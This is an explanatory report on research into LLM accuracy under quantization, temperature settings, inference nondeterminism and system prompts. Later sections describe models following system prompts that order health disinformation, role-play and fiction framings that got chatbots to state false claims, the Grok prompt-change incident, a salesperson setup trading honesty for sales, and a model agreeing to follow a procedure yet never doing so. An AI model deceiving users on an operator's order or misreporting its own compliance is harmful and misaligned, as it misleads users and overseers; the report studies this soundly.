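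SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, lowered the 405B model's MMLU score from 84.0 to 73.3 and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, from 60.0 to 18.2. It changed the 8B and 70B models' MMLU scores by at most 0.2 points. An 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 70B lost only 0.1 points on MMLU, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 16.5 to 2.8. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, also found that the default 8-bit GPTQ recipe noticeably reduced this model's accuracy. They restored it by adding SmoothQuant to the recipe.

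These failures seem to come from the compression recipes, because FP8 versions of both models kept nearly all of their accuracy on the same exams. So 8-bit compression is practically harmless when it is done well, but neither the "8-bit" label nor a good MMLU score guarantees that it was.

Even at 4 bits, compression often reduces accuracy less than the main alternative, which is to use a smaller model. Llama 2 13B scored 53.8 on MMLU when compressed to 6.5 gigabytes with AWQ, while Llama 2 7B at full precision took up 14 gigabytes and scored 47.2.

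### Which facts go first

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that facts should be more vulnerable to compression than skills. A model can work out a sum from general rules, but it has to memorize the year a particular museum opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits (2^9 is 512), and better reasoning can't reduce that. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2024 study of knowledge capacity, estimated that models can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the year would take up the capacity of four or five weights.

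The same study found that this capacity survives rounding to 8 bits. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that models in the earlier study lost more than half of their stored knowledge with 4-bit GPTQ. A 4-bit weight should still have room for 2 bits of knowledge, but rounding a finished model doesn't rearrange what it has stored. In the newer paper's own experiments, the methods it tried for compressing finished models recovered no measurable knowledge below 4 bits. Both studies trained small models on invented biographies and gave them more facts than they could hold. Qwen's much smaller losses at 4 bits suggest that ordinary models have more spare capacity, or at least that common facts survive rounding better.

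Li used the argument to build a test of 1,400 questions, grouped into seven tiers by obscurity. A language model wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. For the harder tiers, Li drew mainly on public databases, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Li also removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

Migdał, in *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, tested 55 compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, a small open model from 2026, on factual questions grouped by difficulty. The original model correctly answered 99.5% of the easiest questions (such as which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy), 78.5% in the third tier, 38% in the fourth and only 3% to 4% in the two hardest. Versions with 5 bits or more did as well as the original, and Migdał thinks a good 4-bit version is probably fine too. Accuracy dropped at 3 bits and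 further at 2, starting with the most obscure facts. At these low precisions, saving a gigabyte through compression reduced accuracy more than saving it by switching to a smaller model would. Migdał's explanation is that training optimizes a smaller model for its size, whereas quantization discards precision without regard to the training data.

Migdał had earlier found that drawings and standard benchmark scores were barely worse at these sizes, so a user who tries a 3-bit model on everyday tasks could easily miss the loss of knowledge.

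*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested several models on the same 2,000 trivia questions before and after compressing their activations to 4 bits. Even with the best settings, each compressed model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed. The facts that fewer models knew were lost first, and different rounding methods removed many of the same facts. Wang and colleagues similarly found larger losses for kinds of fact that the model knew less well to begin with.

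When Mekala and colleagues asked models to write biographies of 100 people, the 4-bit versions lost the most accuracy, up to 3.7 points, on the most famous people. This seems to conflict with the other results, but even at full precision the models were so inaccurate about obscure people that their accuracy had little room to fall. Migdał's test has the same limitation in its two hardest tiers.

A model that forgets a fact may abstain rather than state something false. Most of the loss on the biographies came from abstention, which the scoring treated as failure. Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its responses at full precision and in 52% with NF4. The other recall tests count only correct answers, so they don't show whether a compressed model fabricates more or abstains more. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models still write rare words they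 can no longer define. This gives some reason for concern, because it suggests these models can stay fluent after losing knowledge.

A company can't rely on quantization to delete private text from a model. *Bits and Memories* (2026) tested whether quantized models could still reproduce passages memorised from their training data, and the larger ones reproduced most of them.

Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2024, and compression may damage newer ones more. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which compression did more damage to models trained on more text. Presumably, a model with more training makes fuller use of each weight's precision. Migdał's result at 5 bits is reassuring, but it covers only one recent model.

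### Long inputs

Mekala and colleagues also tested whether compressed models could use inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They compared five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models at full precision with two 8-bit and three 4-bit versions of each. Across all their tasks, including the biographies and some story writing, the two 8-bit versions scored an average of 0.2% and 0.8% lower than the full-precision models. Among the 4-bit versions, AWQ scored 1.8% lower, GPTQ 2.7% and NF4 6.9%.

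The largest loss was on a test in 26 languages that asks a model to find a fact in a long text, or to report that the text doesn't contain it. The test's accuracy score doesn't separate invented facts from missed ones. Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points when compressed to the NF4 format, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6. If all five tasks and all five models count equally, Llama's result accounts for about a third of NF4's average loss.

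The problem affects more than one model, though. At 4 bits, losses in accuracy at finding facts tended to grow as the input got longer, and in the worst case averaged 23% across models at 128,000 tokens. Losses were also larger in other languages than in English. In English, the three 4-bit versions lost 2 to 5 points on inputs of 64,000 tokens or more, while one of them, NF4, lost 14 points in other widely used languages. At 8 bits, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original in every group of languages.

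Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the part of the calculation that tracks each token's position. Attention dilution may also contribute, because an error in the attention scores that is harmless in a short input could hide the relevant token in a long one. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Llama and Qwen.

Compression to 4 bits, at least, is more worrying for long inputs than for rare facts. Losses on rare facts are usually a few points and fairly predictable, but losses on long inputs range from nothing to most of a model's accuracy. A company that wants to run a 4-bit model on long contracts should test that exact version on documents of that length.

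### Misleading prompts

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested whether compression makes models more likely to state falsehoods. They first asked models to judge simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97.2% of the plain statements correctly at 16 bits and 95.1% to 96.8% at 4 bits. Two 2-bit versions scored 85.1% and 68.5%. A 2-bit version of the 70B model scored 97.2%, less than a percentage point below the original model.

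The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A grading model classified 60.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's free-form answers as truthful at 16 bits and 59.2% to 59.6% at 4 bits. Llama 2 13B's score fell about 3 points. Refusals to comment count as truthful, so these figures don't measure knowledge alone.

Fu and colleagues then put one of 15 reworded instructions before the true-or-false questions. Some told the model to be honest, some were neutral and some told it to lie. Instructions to lie often reversed answers that had been correct, while the honest and neutral ones left accuracy fairly stable. The published abstract describes compressed models as "more susceptible" to misleading prompts. But the paper reports that instructions to lie also reversed correct answers in full-precision models, and it doesn't measure how much compression adds. Although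 the experiment is good evidence that such instructions work, it is weak evidence that compression increases their effect.

Fu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations. In the upper layers, the classifier was right almost every time for both the original Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit version, even when the instructions told the model to lie. This suggests that the 4-bit model still represented these facts, although they were easy ones.

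### Equal scores can hide different answers

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 70 of those questions are the same.

| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 70 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 |

The compressed version has lost ten facts and gained ten, so its accuracy score is unchanged. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, call the share of questions that both versions get right "correctness agreement", which is 70% in this example. If both versions have accuracy *a*, agreement can range from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. Two versions with 80% accuracy could therefore share from 60 to 80 correct answers out of 100.

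The measure is useful, but the paper's figures are hard to trust. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81% to 64% when compressed to 8 bits, then stayed at about 64% to 65% down to 3 bits. Another model, Vicuna 7B, gained 10 points at 8 bits. Nothing like this appears in the other studies, so the full-precision models may have run under a different test setup. The paper also takes the highest agreement it found, 68.2%, to mean that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that 31.8% includes questions that both versions got wrong. Based on the paper's accuracies, compression changed the answers to 12.6% of the questions from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a total of 15.4%.

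Khan and T provide cleaner evidence from 8,398 multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3 0.6B, rounding to 8 bits changed 5.0% of the answers but moved accuracy only from 49.6% to 49.5%. Going from 8 bits to 6 changed 15.8% of the answers, and accuracy was 49.8%. The same step changed 9.8% of the larger Qwen3 1.7B's answers. These models are tiny by current standards and their answers were often guesses, so many of the changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, and larger models should change fewer answers.

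Gains and losses can cancel out because compression mostly affects close decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. A copy chooses a different token when the rounding error is larger than the gap between the top two candidates. Among close decisions, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it. The model may therefore lose right answers that were barely ahead and gain others that were barely behind.

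Felicio also found that the share of the model's top choices that change roughly equals the average share of probability that compression moves between tokens. If compression moves 3% of the probability, about 3% of the top choices change. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a 50-token answer would have about a one in five chance of staying the same word for word. Most such changes would affect the wording but not the facts.

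Losses and gains are less likely to balance when a model has to produce the answer itself. A model that changes a wrong answer has a fair chance of choosing the right one from four options, but an open question has many more possible wrong answers. This may partly explain why the trivia test with 4-bit activations showed about three losses for every gain. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU therefore probably understate how many facts a compressed model has lost.

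This matters most to a company that has already checked a model's answers to its own questions. If it switches to a compressed version, some of the answers it approved may now be wrong, even if the average score is unchanged. Comparing the two versions question by question would reveal which answers changed, but it is a poor way to find errors. In Khan and T's tests, disagreement between an 8-bit copy and a lower-precision copy predicted wrong answers no better than the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty did. Asking the same copy again with the options in a different order predicted them better.

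### One model name, several hosts

Hosts that sell access to an open model can run it at different precisions, so two customers who pay for the same named model may get different answers. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. Artificial Analysis more recently found low scores at some hosts, which suggests that the problem persists.

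Neither result shows how many of these hosts compress their models, and compression is hard to detect from outside. Li cites a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues in which statistical tests on a model's text missed quantization about half the time. Neither study measured factual errors, so the best evidence of the harm comes from research on compressed models themselves. That research suggests that a sound 8-bit version would answer short factual questions almost as accurately as the uncompressed model, and that a 4-bit version would typically score a few points lower.

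A customer could compare hosts with a trivia test like Li's, but a loss that small is hard to measure. Suppose the customer asks two hosts the same 1,400 questions, and only one host answers correctly on 10% of them. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 1.7 points either way, so the customer would detect a 3-point loss fairly reliably but would often miss a 1-point loss.

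## Does a lower temperature make answers more accurate?

Lowering the temperature usually changes a model's average accuracy by two percentage points or less, and it doesn't reliably reduce fabrication. It makes answers more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. Several leading models no longer let users set the temperature.

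### How temperature changes the choice of token

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling step divides each score by the temperature T and then applies softmax, the same function that attention uses:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum covers every token. Suppose there are three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. At T = 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the top token's probability rises to 0.87. At T = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

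| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A lower temperature helps when the most likely token is correct. If the correct token is second, its probability can fall, for example, from 0.24 at T = 1 to 0.12 at T = 0.5, and it approaches zero as T does. A low temperature therefore reduces random errors, but when the top token is wrong, it makes the model repeat the error more consistently. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in industry, doesn't treat temperature as a remedy because a lower setting can't correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model's weights.

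The net effect depends on how often the top token is right. Suppose the three tokens in the example are right 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, as their probabilities imply. Greedy decoding would then be right 67% of the time, but sampling at T = 1 would be right only 51% of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²). Temperature matters much less if the model is rarely this undecided. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 5 higher than that of its only serious rival already has a 99.3% chance of being chosen.

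### Accuracy between zero and one

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, law and mathematics. Each model answered each question ten times at each temperature. Between 0 and 1, temperature had no statistically significant effect on any model's accuracy. Above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent.

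The models tended to get a given question right almost every time or wrong almost every time, which helps to explain why temperature mattered so little. In a larger test of GPT-3.5, two of the ten problem sets were exceptions. The model's accuracy on individual questions in these sets changed significantly with temperature, because at zero it got each question either always right or always wrong, but its average accuracy stayed similar.

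These results don't rule out a small effect. Most of the models got slightly worse as the temperature rose. The statistical test also treated the results at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions, so the large differences in difficulty between questions could have hidden a change of a point or two.

The exam tested reasoning more than knowledge, and the models tested on it are now old. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and gave full credit only for answers that included every documented version. Four recent open models answered all the questions from memory at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The share of complete answers changed by less than half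 a percentage point for every model. Answers counted as failed if they contained an incorrect fact or gave none of the documented versions. The failure rate was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower at temperature 0 for three models and 0.9 points higher for the fourth.

One of these models, Qwen3.6 35B, gave complete answers to 17.0% of the questions in the study's main test and 16.0% in the temperature experiment, apparently at T = 1 both times. Changing the temperature moved its score by only 0.2 points, so repeating the test seems to have changed the score more than temperature did.

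*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly. It reports that accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and that small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the study measured only how often right answers became wrong. It left out every case in which a random choice could have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

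Weaker models may make more errors as temperature rises. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about a supplied text, and most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1. The score of Falcon 7B, a small older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

### Fabrication and endless repetition

Roig reports the largest set of temperature results for questions about supplied documents. The study covers 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, with eight runs of each at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations (60%). With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points. With 200,000 tokens, most gaps were smaller than that. A few models were more sensitive, including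 Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points at 32,000 tokens. Temperature mattered most on questions that combine several documents, where the gap reached 12 points for one model. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature, with the best and worst models over 70 points apart.

Fabrication on trap questions was lowest at one of the higher temperatures in 48 of the 90 combinations, or 53%. Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models is too strong, because this figure compares zero with the best of three higher settings. If temperature had no effect, fabrication would be lowest at zero about a quarter of the time, but it was lowest there 47% of the time. That is roughly what one would expect if about half the models fabricated slightly less with more randomness and the other half slightly more. So someone who hasn't tested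 a particular model has little reason to expect either a high or a low temperature to reduce its fabrication.

Randomness sometimes helps. For example, if a model is slightly more likely to invent a name than to respond that the document gives none, greedy decoding will produce an invented name every time, while sampling will sometimes produce the correct response.

*Grounded Optimization* (2026) shows how easily a small test of temperature can mislead. It used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.5 hallucinations per document at T = 0 and 1.8 at T = 1. With the paper's safeguards on, the average instead rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The counts imply only about 25 documents per setting, so that rise is from three hallucinations to six. The paper rightly interprets the decrease without safeguards with caution, because the results varied more between documents than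 between temperatures.

Roig's clearest finding about temperature is that models given long inputs are more likely at temperature zero to start repeating themselves and continue until they reach the limit on output length. This was rare with 32,000 tokens of documents but more common with longer inputs. The table shows the share of responses that hit the limit for some of the most affected models.

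| Model | Tokens of documents | T = 0 | T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 200,000 | 13.29% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 0.05% |

Roig's explanation is that a repeated phrase can make its own continuation the most probable next text. Greedy decoding then cannot leave the loop, whereas sampling gives the model a chance to leave at every token. For GLM 4.7, these loops were 48 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1, a difference of about 2.5 responses in 100. The ratio is so large mainly because loops were very rare at T = 1.

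A response that never ends gives the user no usable answer, though it isn't a false statement. For long documents, the risk of endless responses is a better reason to avoid a temperature of zero than the fabrication results are. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. Penalising repeated tokens might also break the loops, but Roig didn't test that.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

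Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it doesn't sample randomly, because the model's token scores can vary slightly between runs.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of such additions for each token, with more digits but the same problem.

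Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies batch size as the usual reason the order of additions changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Another common explanation is that a chip's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab got identical results when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip.

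The resulting differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can reverse which one scores higher. Compression also changes answers by reversing near-ties like these. After one reversal, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can drift apart.

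Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The lab didn't check how many of the 80 texts contained errors, so the experiment shows that wording varies at temperature zero, but not whether factual reliability does. A smaller test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3 8B in five different batch arrangements. Only the run in a batch of eight differed from the run on its own, starting at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 made no difference, so larger batches don't necessarily change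 the output more.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the relevant software so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26.

### Different chips and different software

Different chips also add numbers in different orders, but average accuracy barely changed in Roig's comparison of Nvidia and AMD chips. Roig also tested some models on Intel chips. The study lists results at T = 1 for seven models, and the largest gap between platforms was 1.5 points, for the very weak Llama 3.2 3B. The gaps were just as small in Roig's examples with longer inputs.

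Roig notes that temperature made 1.3 to 9.4 times as much difference as hardware, depending on the model. The lower end of that range means little, because the hardware figure is the gap between two results, while the temperature figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of four. If the results varied only by chance, the temperature figure would still be about 1.8 times as large on average.

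The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which had a higher fabrication rate on the AMD machines at 32,000 tokens of documents. That rate was exactly 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, while the Nvidia rate rose from 6.35% to 8.43% as temperature increased. An identical rate at three temperatures suggests a fault, and the AMD rate varied normally at 128,000 tokens. Roig suspects the cause was the AMD servers' software, which was about two months older. Roig had previously seen DeepSeek score lower on Nvidia instead, and that difference disappeared once both machines ran the same software version.

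This explanation is plausible, but Roig didn't rerun the 32,000-token test with matching software to confirm it. If it's right, a routine software update could change a model's fabrication rate by 6 to 8 points, much more than temperature usually does, even when the weights, prompt and temperature stay the same.

### Scores from a single run

Many published test scores come from one run, so some of the difference between two models may be due to chance. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It has a 50% chance of getting each of 200 questions right, and always gives the same answer to the rest. The standard deviation of its score between runs is √(200 × 0.25)/1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. If two such models each take the test once, a gap of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. On a test of 30 questions with the same share of uncertain answers, the standard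 deviation is about 4 points.

Temperature zero removes most but not all of this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small reasoning model at 16-bit precision, accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or about three questions. At 32-bit precision the variation almost disappeared.

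The size of the effect on ordinary tests is less clear. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues as showing that accuracy can vary by double digits between repeated runs at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, cites Atil and colleagues for a variation of "a few points". Short factual answers probably vary less than mathematics does, because they have fewer tokens at which two runs can diverge.

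Testing at temperature zero can also hide errors that users will see. In the three-token example, greedy decoding always gives the correct answer if the top token is right, so the test records no errors. A user at T = 1 would get a wrong answer a third of the time. The test score would be the same for a question on which the model is practically certain. Developers who want to know the error rate in use should therefore test at the temperature their users will get, and average several runs.

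### Models that fix the temperature

Users can no longer set the temperature of many leading models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so nobody outside the company can set their temperature. Some of the smaller GPT-6 models still accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off. The restriction predates GPT-6. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message from GPT-5 mini that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1.

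Anthropic similarly restricts sampling settings on some of its models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores temperature and two related settings. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that the restriction also applies to those two models, whose thinking mode is always on.

Some models don't accept a temperature setting, which makes some published test conditions unreliable. *M-GATE* puts an asterisk next to its temperature-zero results for models that ran at their default instead. Other studies may be less careful. Pan and colleagues state that they ran commercial models at temperature zero, including Claude Sonnet 5, but according to OpenRouter that model ignores the setting, so its score probably reflects Anthropic's default temperature.

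Users who lose the temperature setting probably lose little accuracy, since the effect was small in Pan and colleagues' experiment. They lose more in repeatability. *M-GATE* points out that reasoning models vary the most between runs, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. A company that checks an answer once can't assume that the next user will get the same one.

Users can recover some of the benefit of a low temperature by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the most likely one is correct, asking three times would give the right result about 77% of the time, and asking more times would bring this close to 100%. But if the most likely answer is wrong, asking more times makes the error more likely, just as a lower temperature does.

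## How far can a system prompt make a model say false things?

A system prompt can make some models answer nearly every question on a topic falsely, including questions they normally get right. Ordinary instructions can also raise the error rate. Telling some models to answer briefly made them up to 20% worse at resisting misinformation. Instructions not to make things up reduce fabrication in some models, but they made one model miss many facts in the text it was given.

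An operator can cause false statements in three ways. The operator can order them, for example by telling a health chatbot to give wrong answers. The operator can set a goal that false statements help achieve, such as selling as much of a product as possible. Or the operator can give an instruction that seems unrelated to truth, such as to answer in a few words, and get more errors as a side effect. In all three cases, the user usually can't see the instruction behind the false answer.

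### Why models follow the system prompt

A system prompt is text at the start of a model's context, and models learn in training to give it authority. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of whether prompts can stop models from cheating on hacking tests, describes a training method by Wallace and colleagues called the instruction hierarchy. It teaches models to put the system prompt above the user's messages and above text from third parties, such as web pages. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot needs this because otherwise any user could tell the chatbot to ignore the company's rules. But a model trained this way will also tend to obey a dishonest operator.

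Training models to follow system prompts doesn't work reliably. *Every Model Cheats* cites one study in which models often broke system-prompt rules when other text conflicted with them, even though nobody was attacking the models. In another, signs of authority or expertise in a message influenced models more than whether the message came from the operator or the user. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed every time to follow a procedure but never followed it. An operator who writes "be accurate" in a system prompt therefore can't assume it has any effect.

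### The difference between lying and error

A model that gives a false answer may still have the right one stored in its weights. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from lying by comparing a model's answers to the same question under different instructions. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model fails to give a correct answer when asked plainly, and the lying rate is the same probability when the prompt orders or rewards a false answer.

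Suppose a model names the capital of Australia correctly 97% of the time when asked plainly and 5% of the time when told to lie. Its hallucination rate is 3% and its lying rate is 95%. Missing knowledge can't explain the 92-point difference, because only the instruction changed. "Lying" here describes how the output depends on the prompt and doesn't require humanlike intentions.

Huan and colleagues also looked for where a lie forms inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by reading off the model's provisional next token at each layer. When the prompt asked for a lie about Australia's capital, candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the reply began, at the fixed marker tokens that the chat format puts between the question and the reply. At those tokens, the model drew on the subject of the question at around layer 10 and on the instruction to lie at around layers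 11 and 12. Switching off part of the computation there often made the model give the true answer.

They then switched off individual attention heads and tested the model on questions it almost always got right when asked plainly and almost always got wrong when told to lie. With 12 of its 1,024 heads off, the model lied no more often than it normally made mistakes. This is strong evidence that the correct answers were still available, at least for easy facts in a small model. Fu and colleagues' classifier supports the same conclusion, since it could tell true statements from false ones inside a compressed model told to lie.

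More training data or a search tool could help a model that lacks a fact, but neither would help if the operator has ordered the model to state the opposite.

### Orders to give false health advice

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate misuse in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*. They gave five models a system prompt with instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in an authoritative, scientific tone. According to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), the prompt also included instructions to invent references and credit them to real journals. The researchers asked each model ten questions, each one twice.

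GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it in 8 of 20, for a total of 88 out of 100. The responses claimed, for example, that vaccines cause autism and that HIV spreads through the air. Models of this size would rarely say such things unless instructed to, so the experiment measures instruction-following rather than knowledge.

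Twenty responses per model is a small sample. Even if the responses were independent, Claude's 40% would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%, and asking each question twice makes the responses less independent. But the difference between Claude and the other models is too large to be chance. The University of South Australia (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that partial resistance proves effective safeguards are technically achievable. That is fair, but the evidence is a single model that still complied 40% of the time.

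The researchers also looked at OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised chatbots. RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports a 97% disinformation rate for public chatbots there. The researchers had searched for chatbots that seemed to give disinformation, so this rate doesn't apply to the store as a whole.

Much the same team later tested newer models, but typed their requests as users instead of setting a system prompt. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests for false health content to each of six public chatbots in November 2025. Thirty requests were direct, 30 asked the chatbot to play a character and 30 were framed as fiction. The table shows how often each chatbot presented a false claim as fact without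 a correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot and model | Direct request | Playing a character | Fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

Gemini refused every direct request and complied with almost all the others, so testing only one type of request can be misleading. The fiction column is probably the least worrying, because a false claim in a story the user asked for deceives nobody unless someone presents it as fact.

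The product around a model also seems to matter. When a similar team ran the direct requests in 2023, ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, but ChatGPT produced disinformation and Copilot refused every time. By 2025 the results had reversed, though the two products then ran slightly different models. Each company adds its own instructions and filters, and the study can't separate their effects.

These results don't show how GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 would respond to the same instructions in a system prompt. A model trained to give operators' instructions more weight than users' might well comply more often, and a public chatbot may have filters that don't apply when developers build on the model directly. A model that refuses at first may also comply after repeated requests. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, an OpenAI model used through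 Copilot produced medical disinformation in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of prompting. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly everything the testers asked for.

### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to tell users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok made these false statements for several hours, in replies to unrelated questions.

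xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

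xAI didn't disclose who made the change or exactly how. Grok itself told users that its prompt ordered it to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even in reply to unrelated questions. This fits what users saw, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats it as unreliable, because a model can invent an account of its own instructions as easily as anything else.

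Nobody published a count of the affected replies, so the case provides no error rate. But it shows that a prompt change can spread a falsehood across a whole service within hours. Any test of Grok's accuracy from the week before could not have detected this falsehood.

### Goals that reward false statements

An operator can get false statements from a model without asking for them. Huan and colleagues had a model play a salesperson and talk to a simulated buyer for three rounds about a product with known strengths and weaknesses. They scored each conversation for honesty and sales. They could increase either score by changing the salesperson's personality in the prompt, but beyond a certain point, increasing one lowered the other.

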